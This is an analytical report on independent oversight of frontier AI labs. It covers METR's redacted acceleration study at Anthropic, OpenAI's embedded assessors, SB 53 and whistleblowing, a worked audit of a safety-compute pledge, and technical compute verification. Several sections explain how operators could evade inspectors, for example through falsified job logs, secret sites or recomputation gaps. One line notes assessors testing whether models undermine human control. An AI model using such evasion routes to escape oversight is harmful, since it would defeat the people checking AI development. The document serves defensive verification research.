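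Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. A substantial acceleration is therefore likely, but the factor of two is much less certain than the headlines suggested.

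Access mattered because some of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. A regulator who tracked only the compute behind Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change. This is a good reason to measure internal inference and staff time as well, even though those figures are harder to interpret.

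Interviews and surveys were less reliable. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had only doubled. The employees may have sped up tasks that weren't holding the research back, or overestimated the benefit. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, saying the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR cited the sample size, the survey's framing and its own research on how poorly people answer such questions.

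Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers learn, for example, that METR saw no convincing sign of an obstacle that would slow Anthropic's progress within a year, but can't check how it reached that view.

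Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. That danger is real and would apply to many detailed records of how a company uses its compute. But METR said the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

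Through its access, METR also found that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The public sentence was defensible but misleading, and nobody could have shown this without reading both versions.

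### OpenAI's four assessors

METR's study ended after eleven weeks, and Anthropic treats it as separate from its later plan for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access to its systems, records or staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding because testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier, and because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. Testing a finished model also doesn't show how compute was allocated, such as how many chips the safety team received.

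In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses the staff they may speak to and can withhold some information |
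| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Covers one run, and less than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, and thezvi reports that Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with wider access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will work on site and share its findings with both OpenAI and the public.

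OpenAI says the assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. That is much more than outside testers usually get when a company gives them a nearly finished model.

The assessors still have much less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones'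 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes the access as "scoped".

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. A cautious start is understandable when a company is opening its most valuable secrets to outsiders, but Altman's pledge did not mention a list of approved colleagues. Unlike the assessors, an employee who hears about a budget cut can ask about it without permission.

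thezvi welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their published assignments don't cover how OpenAI divides its compute or staff either. All four could finish their work successfully without establishing whether safety research received more chips.

The rules on publication matter as much as access. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

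Apollo faces a stricter rule about what it learns in conversation. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an assessor under Apollo's rules had heard about the Superalignment team's refused requests for compute, they would have needed to find those requests in OpenAI's records or ask the company to confirm them. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and people with grudges, but it also lets the company keep unrecorded facts out of the assessment by declining to confirm them. Apollo's right to report such refusals partly offsets this, since readers would notice if they were frequent.

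Assessors also need funding. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and paying for the work itself. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An assessor that depends on a company's fees may worry about losing future work if its report is unfavourable. METR avoids such fees and has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and can't work inside every leading developer at once.

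### Reporting duties and employees who speak up

An evaluator invited by a company has to accept the company's terms, whereas a law can require the company to report certain facts and can protect employees who reveal others. California's SB 53 does both to some extent, but it doesn't require companies to disclose how they divide their compute, training effort or staff.

SB 53 requires developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their published frameworks. California could therefore enforce a company's promise in its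 framework to devote a certain share of its resources to safety.

SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on the response.

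If a planner at the invented lab reported that chips promised to the safety team had gone to a product launch, SB 53 would probably not protect the planner. The planner's job isn't to manage safety risks, and a broken promise about chips isn't by itself a catastrophic danger. The law's list of people to whom employees may report also leaves out private evaluators, even those working in the same building.

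In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to CNBC, a company spokesperson said the researchers had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to working with external assessors.

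The two accounts could overlap, since an employee could break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders lack the evidence to judge whether the dismissals were justified. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If this fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from interviews even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would help both sides.

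Bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to remove that protection. The bill seems better suited to reports of danger than to complaints that a company missed a compute target.

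The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would have the government license independent verification organisations and authorise them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, whose policy nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for income might start "rubber-stamping stuff". California has already passed two similar laws, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. These measures would help check allocation only if a safety criterion depended on how a company used its resources.

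Lawsuits can also reveal internal records. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the case goes ahead, the state could ask for budgets and records of refused compute requests as evidence. But a lawsuit usually begins after something has gone wrong, and much of what the parties exchange may stay confidential.

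### Auditing the claim "10 percent for safety"

Suppose the invented lab announces that safety now gets 60 of its 600 units of research and safety compute, or 10 percent, up from 50 units the year before. It agrees to let an independent auditor check the claim. The audit results below are hypothetical.

The auditor writes down a definition of safety work before seeing any records, so that the results can't influence it. The definition includes research on controlling models and tests for dangerous abilities, but not monitoring customers' requests. The auditor puts work that serves both safety and capability in a separate group. The audit covers a whole year, so the timing of training runs can't distort safety's share.

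The auditor next checks the **job records**. The software that assigns chips to jobs typically logs who started each job, which project it belonged to, how many chips it used and for how long. The auditor adds up the chip-hours and compares the total with the lab's contracts and bills for compute. The lab could still falsify the log, and detecting this might require independent measurements of the chips. In this case the totals agree, and jobs totaling 60 units are labeled as safety work.

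No auditor can read every job's code, so this one samples jobs. Each job's chance of selection is proportional to the compute it used, because one large run can matter more than thousands of small tests. The auditor examines 200 selections with a safety label and finds that 150 are purely safety work, 30 also serve capability and 20 have little to do with safety. These proportions divide the 60 units into 45, 9 and 6.

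The auditor must also look for safety work among the other 540 units. Of 1,000 selections from this group, 10 are purely safety work, which adds 5.4 units. This second sample needs to be larger because even a 1 percent error in so large a group changes the result noticeably.

The lab therefore used about 50.4 units, or 8.4 percent, for pure safety work. With a margin of error of about 5 units, the true share is probably between 7.6 and 9.2 percent, which is below the claim. Counting the dual-purpose jobs as safety work raises the estimate to 59.4 units, or 9.9 percent, which is consistent with the claim. Whether the lab was honest depends mostly on how it described those jobs when it announced the figure.

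At 15 minutes each, 1,200 selections would take one person seven and a half weeks to classify, about a quarter of the staff time that METR spent at Anthropic. AI agents could classify them faster, but they need supervision. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who used agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", Mother Jones reports. The auditor should recheck a random sample of anything an agent classifies.

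Records of completed jobs don't show the experiments that researchers wanted to run but couldn't, but an auditor can learn about these through interviews. The auditor chooses people at random from the safety and capability teams instead of accepting a list from management. Questions about specific events, such as when a team last asked for more chips and what answer it got, are useful because the answers are easier to check than opinions about the company's priorities. The auditor also asks whether safety jobs ran only when nobody else wanted the chips, and whether anyone changed project labels after the announcement.

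The last step is to estimate what the lab would have done anyway. Suppose a budget from before the pledge had already set aside 45 units for work that meets the strict definition. The table shows the claim up to this point.

| Stage of the audit | Units | Share of 600 units |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's claim | 60 | 10% |
| After removing jobs with little connection to safety | 54 | 9% |
| After adding safety jobs without a safety label | 59.4 | 9.9% |
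| After removing jobs that also serve capability | 50.4 | 8.4% |
| Beyond what the lab had already planned | 5.4 | 0.9% |

The announcement suggested an increase of 10 units, but the auditor attributes only about 5.4 to the pledge. Given the margin of error, the real effect could be anywhere from near zero to 10 units. A bigger sample would narrow this range, but the old budget would still be an imperfect guide to what the lab would have spent without the pledge. The lab might have increased safety spending later for other reasons, or managers who knew the pledge was coming might have planned a low figure to make the increase look larger. The auditor can reduce this second risk by using budgets from before anyone at the lab proposed the pledge.

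## Checking allocation through chips and data centres

The auditor in the last example would need independent measurements of the chips to detect a falsified job log. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is a better target for governance than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it, and because very few companies make the chips.

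Regulators hardly use this advantage yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU's compute threshold and the revoked American one both depend on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. Most available methods come from research on treaties between rival governments, where the aim is to detect a large secret project. Checking how a company divides its training effort requires finer measurements and often a different kind of evidence.

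### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting compares the compute a site could have delivered with the uses its operator has declared and shown. If verified jobs explain nearly all of it, too little is left for a large secret run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the method in detail, though their working paper had not been through formal peer review. An inspection could follow these steps:

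1. Inspectors count the chips and record their serial numbers. Cameras then show whether anyone moves them.
2. Electricity meters on the servers record how many hours the chips were active, which gives the site's capacity in chip-hours.
3. The operator declares every large job, with its code, its data and copies of the model saved along the way.
4. Inspectors re-run random parts of these jobs on chips that both sides trust, and compare the results.
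5. They add up the compute that the verified jobs needed.
6. They subtract this from the site's capacity and investigate the remainder.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that countries could count chips and keep job registers within a year, but that methods for re-running jobs would take one to five years to develop.

The fifth step is difficult because the same job can take very different amounts of chip time. A site with 4,000 of the chips from the earlier cost example, all active for 98 days, provides 9.4 million chip-hours, just enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations at 30 percent utilisation. If the operator declares only that run, the share of chip time it accounts for depends on the utilisation that inspectors expect from a competent operator.

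| Expected utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 million | 0% |
| 40% | 7.0 million | 25% |
| 50% | 5.6 million | 40% |

Baker and colleagues say that developers commonly reach about 50 percent efficiency in training. If inspectors expected that level, an honest operator whose slow software reached only 30 percent would seem to be hiding 40 percent of its chip time. If inspectors expected only 30 percent, an operator with fast software could finish the declared run early and use the spare time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest giving slow operators technical help to reach the expected efficiency, which would also cut their electricity bills.

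Even good accounting may be too coarse to check allocation. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the hypothetical lab's 1,000 units, the remaining 50 would be too few for its yearly pretraining but would equal its entire safety budget.

### The missing third

Inspectors could instead estimate how many operations the chips performed, mainly from the power they drew, but this can mislead. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A third of the work is then unexplained, although the operator has hidden nothing.

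The extra operations come from recomputation. During training, a model makes a prediction, which produces many intermediate results that the training program uses to work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed. The declaration includes each necessary calculation only once, but the repeated calculations also use power and so raise the power readings.

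The missing 5 × 10²⁴ operations are more than DeepSeek needed to train V3. If inspectors accepted recomputation as an explanation without checking it, an operator that stored its intermediate results instead of recomputing them could use the difference for a secret run of that size. If inspectors always rejected the explanation, they would wrongly suspect operators that really had recomputed.

A third is also more than ordinary recomputation would explain. In the earlier formula for training operations, the prediction accounts for two of the six operations per parameter. Repeating it once raises the total to eight, so the formula would leave a quarter of the work unexplained. If inspectors allowed for only that one repetition, the operator in the example would still have to account for 11 percent of the work.

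A better solution is to measure the recomputation. Inspectors re-run part of the job with the operator's code and count the operations the chips perform. If the sample shows three operations for every two necessary ones, recomputation explains the full 1.5 × 10²⁵. They also have to check that the code doesn't contain pointless work that makes the job look bigger. A rule could forbid recomputation, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient.

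### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues identify four ways to break an agreement of this kind. An operator can describe a job falsely, openly run a job that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run a secret job at a known site, or use a secret site. A rational cheat picks whichever is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false descriptions but only 20 percent of secret sites, the cheat would use a secret site, and the scheme would have only about a 20 percent chance of catching it. The paper therefore proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four methods.

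| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Flaws are hard to fix after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure power draw and other physical signals | Readings are imprecise and need re-running as a supplement |
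| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments investigate with their own agencies | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Taps and sensors sit outside the chips, so engineers can add some of them to existing data centres. One meter per server rack is cheaper but less precise than one per chip, and fitting every data-centre chip would take millions of devices. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all three technical layers until much more research is done.

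The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would probably involve many people who knew something about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. There they could read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. This would also help inspectors check safety pledges, since a safety researcher might quickly notice that a large job labelled as safety work had nothing to do with their team. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

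### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses measurements of chip activity, such as power draw, network traffic and memory use, to infer what kind of job the chips are running. Ansari reports that classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, and considers them ready for use where operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their jobs, and their accuracy falls when a developer spreads a run across several cloud providers.

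Even a classifier that is 95 percent accurate can produce mostly false alarms when few jobs are AI training. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95 percent of each kind. It flags 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the others, so only 28 percent of the flagged jobs are training. This is good enough for choosing which jobs to investigate, but a regulator couldn't fine anyone on the result alone.

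Power monitoring by itself is less precise. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A steady load like this shows that a cluster is busy but doesn't show that it is training AI, because climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training.

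Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction further, because a model's practice attempts are themselves inference. If 100 of the invented lab's 150 units of reinforcement learning go to running attempts, a classifier may group them with the 400 units that serve customers. The lab could then expand its reinforcement learning and appear to have moved compute to customers. Chip activity doesn't show whether a request came from a paying customer or one of the lab's own research agents, so an inspector would also need account and billing records.

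Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links outside it. Such a group can answer text requests but can't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors can check the network equipment without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think countries could be ready to do so within a year. Ansari is more doubtful, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

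The limit would also allow small experiments. At 30 percent utilisation, 128 of the chips in the example perform about 10²³ operations in a month, enough to reach the revoked US reporting threshold for biological sequence models. A lab that promised to move compute from experiments to serving customers could continue many of its experiments on the restricted chips.

### Checking the code and data

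Re-running parts of the training gives inspectors much more detail. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and the data used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy and check whether it produces the later one. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021, and Yonadav Shavit adapted it to regulation in 2023.

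If an operator has falsified 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals, checking 60 at random has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false interval and uses about 6 percent as much compute as the original run. Sampling is less reliable against smaller deceptions. If only 10 intervals are false, the chance drops to 46 percent.

A matching result also doesn't prove that the training happened as described, since an operator might fabricate a record that passes the test. In 2023, Dami Choi and colleagues proposed further checks, known as proofs of training data. The model's starting values and the order of its data must be verifiably random, which makes it much harder to plan a false record in advance. Each saved copy of the model should also be unusually good at predicting the examples it was just trained on, because models briefly memorise recent data. Researchers have done only limited testing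 of these checks, and Ansari rates proofs of training as still needing research.

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round numbers, and the rounding can change with the order in which they add the numbers. Baker and colleagues think developers can remove this variation from inference with little overhead. In some training experiments, the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

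Reinforcement learning is again a problem. The model generates much of its own data during training, so nobody can fix a random order beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the program generates the data, but this is still only an idea. Because developers choose reinforcement learning tasks by capability area, data from this stage would be the most informative about allocation, yet one of the best checks on training data is weakest here.

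### Two runs with the same chip activity

Suppose the invented lab does two reinforcement learning runs of 30 units each, one on coding and the other on forecasting. Both start from the same model, make the same number of attempts and produce answers of the same length. The chips perform the same kinds of operations in the same quantities, because they process every token as a list of numbers. Power draw and network traffic would be nearly identical. The coding run might make more use of ordinary processors, which run the tests, but a forecasting run with a search tool could do the same.

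An inspector who saw the practice tasks could tell the runs apart immediately, but the code and data still might not show what the training was for. A safety team may train a deceptive model to test its detection methods, and that run could look just like an attempt to build one for use. To tell the difference, an inspector needs the research plan, interviews with the team and some record of what happened to the model afterwards.

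The table ranks four claims from easiest to hardest to establish. The readiness ratings for the first three are Ansari's.

| Claim | Main evidence | Readiness | Known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips exist | Inspections, serial numbers, supply records | Inspections are possible now; chip registers are near-term | Depends on finding every site |
| They are training a model | Power, network and memory measurements | Possible now with cooperation; near-term against evasion | 95% in cooperative tests; unknown for power alone |
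| The run used the declared code and data | Saved models, data, code and trusted chips | Needs research and development | Limited experiments |
| The training served the stated purpose | Practice tasks, plans and interviews | No technical test | A matter of judgement |

A regulator could thus verify a limit on the size of training runs with evidence for the first two claims. It would need evidence for the third to check that a lab had moved 30 units from coding to forecasting, and often for the fourth to check a pledge about safety research.

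### Protecting the operator's secrets

Re-running a job requires its code, data and model parameters, which competitors and foreign spies want. One solution is a trusted cluster, a small computing site that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and secure the chips, so they can trust the results. The operator controls what information leaves the site and can limit it to a single answer, such as whether a job matched its declaration. For a company pledge, the answer might be whether safety jobs used at least the promised share of compute.

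IFP cites RAND's cost estimates for a related kind of building, a highly secure data centre for running models. A small demonstration would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. The leading developers could easily afford this, but it is several times the current budget of CAISI, the US government's testing office.

Confidential computing might do the same job without a separate building. It is a chip feature that runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so each side can keep its information from the other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. But Baker and colleagues list many past failures in hardware security features, including some found by researchers with small budgets. They doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government.

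Inspectors can re-run inference only if somebody keeps customers' requests, so this data also needs protection. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the requests would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing them, so the main objection is privacy. Operators could keep the data for only a few days, store it in the customer's own country, or let large customers hold it themselves.

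Simpler methods exist if the operator accepts more exposure. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could read the code directly. They also describe a compromise in which an inspector reads the code once while measuring the chips' power draw and network activity, and later checks only that the measurements still match. If they change, the inspector asks to see the code again. This would suit a data centre that runs the same models for customers every day better than one where researchers start new experiments every hour.

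### Undeclared sites

Even perfect checks at known data centres are of little use if the operator has others that inspectors don't know about. Satellites can spot large construction projects, but their images rarely show whether a building contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. With so few plants, inspectors could record most new chips before they are sold, but chips already in use are harder to trace.

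Servers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip is. They send it a signed challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. These checks would show that a chip hadn't left the country, but not what it was doing.

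A company may also use sites that belong to somebody else. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it rented through a cloud service. A count of Moonshot's own chips, or of all the chips in China, would have missed that run. Checking a company's allocation therefore also requires records from its cloud providers.

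### Domestic law and agreements between rivals

Within one country, a regulator can already get much of this evidence. Cloud providers record how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for that use. The regulator can compare those records with the developer's declarations, question employees and punish anyone who lies. IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology, because companies fear legal action.

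Legal powers would help a domestic regulator investigate the unexplained third. It could order the developer to hand over its training code and ask an engineer, under threat of prosecution, how much recomputation the training involved. The engineer could still lie to protect the employer, but would risk a conviction. If the gap appeared at a data centre run by a foreign government, the engineer would answer to that government, which could also falsify the records.

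Rival states therefore need evidence that holds up even if the other side cheats. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave traces, even if it remains possible, which is also how international nuclear inspectors work. When a result is suspicious but inconclusive, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the operator switch off some of its chips until the question is settled. Such a procedure would be necessary from the start because some gaps, like the one from recomputation, are innocent.

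Some chip designs would enforce an agreement as well as check it, by blocking forbidden jobs or disabling the chip unless its licence is regularly renewed. But whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, and Ansari considers this political problem harder than the technical one. Requiring several governments to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger, though nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

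### Proposals for a US consortium and a verifiable data centre

IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led by CAISI and industry. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to be able to check and by when, fund research teams, and give them hardware. Hardware prices are a serious obstacle, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

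The consortium would also run prize competitions. Small prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as classifying workloads from sensor readings. In a larger contest, each team would receive a computing cluster of less than one megawatt and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest could supply missing figures, such as how often each method misses a violation or wrongly flags an honest operator. However, results from small clusters might not hold for a site with 100,000 chips.

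IFP therefore also wants a pilot data centre where all the parts work together, at an acceptable cost, on the kinds of jobs leading developers run. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat its safeguards, and IFP expects several rounds of pilots before a complete version works. The consortium would also fund data centres built for verifiable inference. These centres would suit a plan to move compute from research to customers, because the operator could show that the chips were running a particular released model. The operator would still need customer records to prove that the requests came from outside the company.

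Philanthropists could set up the consortium alone, but IFP thinks government involvement would help bring the leading companies together and keep the research focused on what treaties need. One precedent is Project Vela, in which the US military's research agency developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Vela's researchers could look for the physical effects of an explosion, whereas an AI verification programme has to find out what ordinary-looking calculations are for. It may also have much less time, because some developers expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Ansari cites estimates that chips with built-in compute meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.
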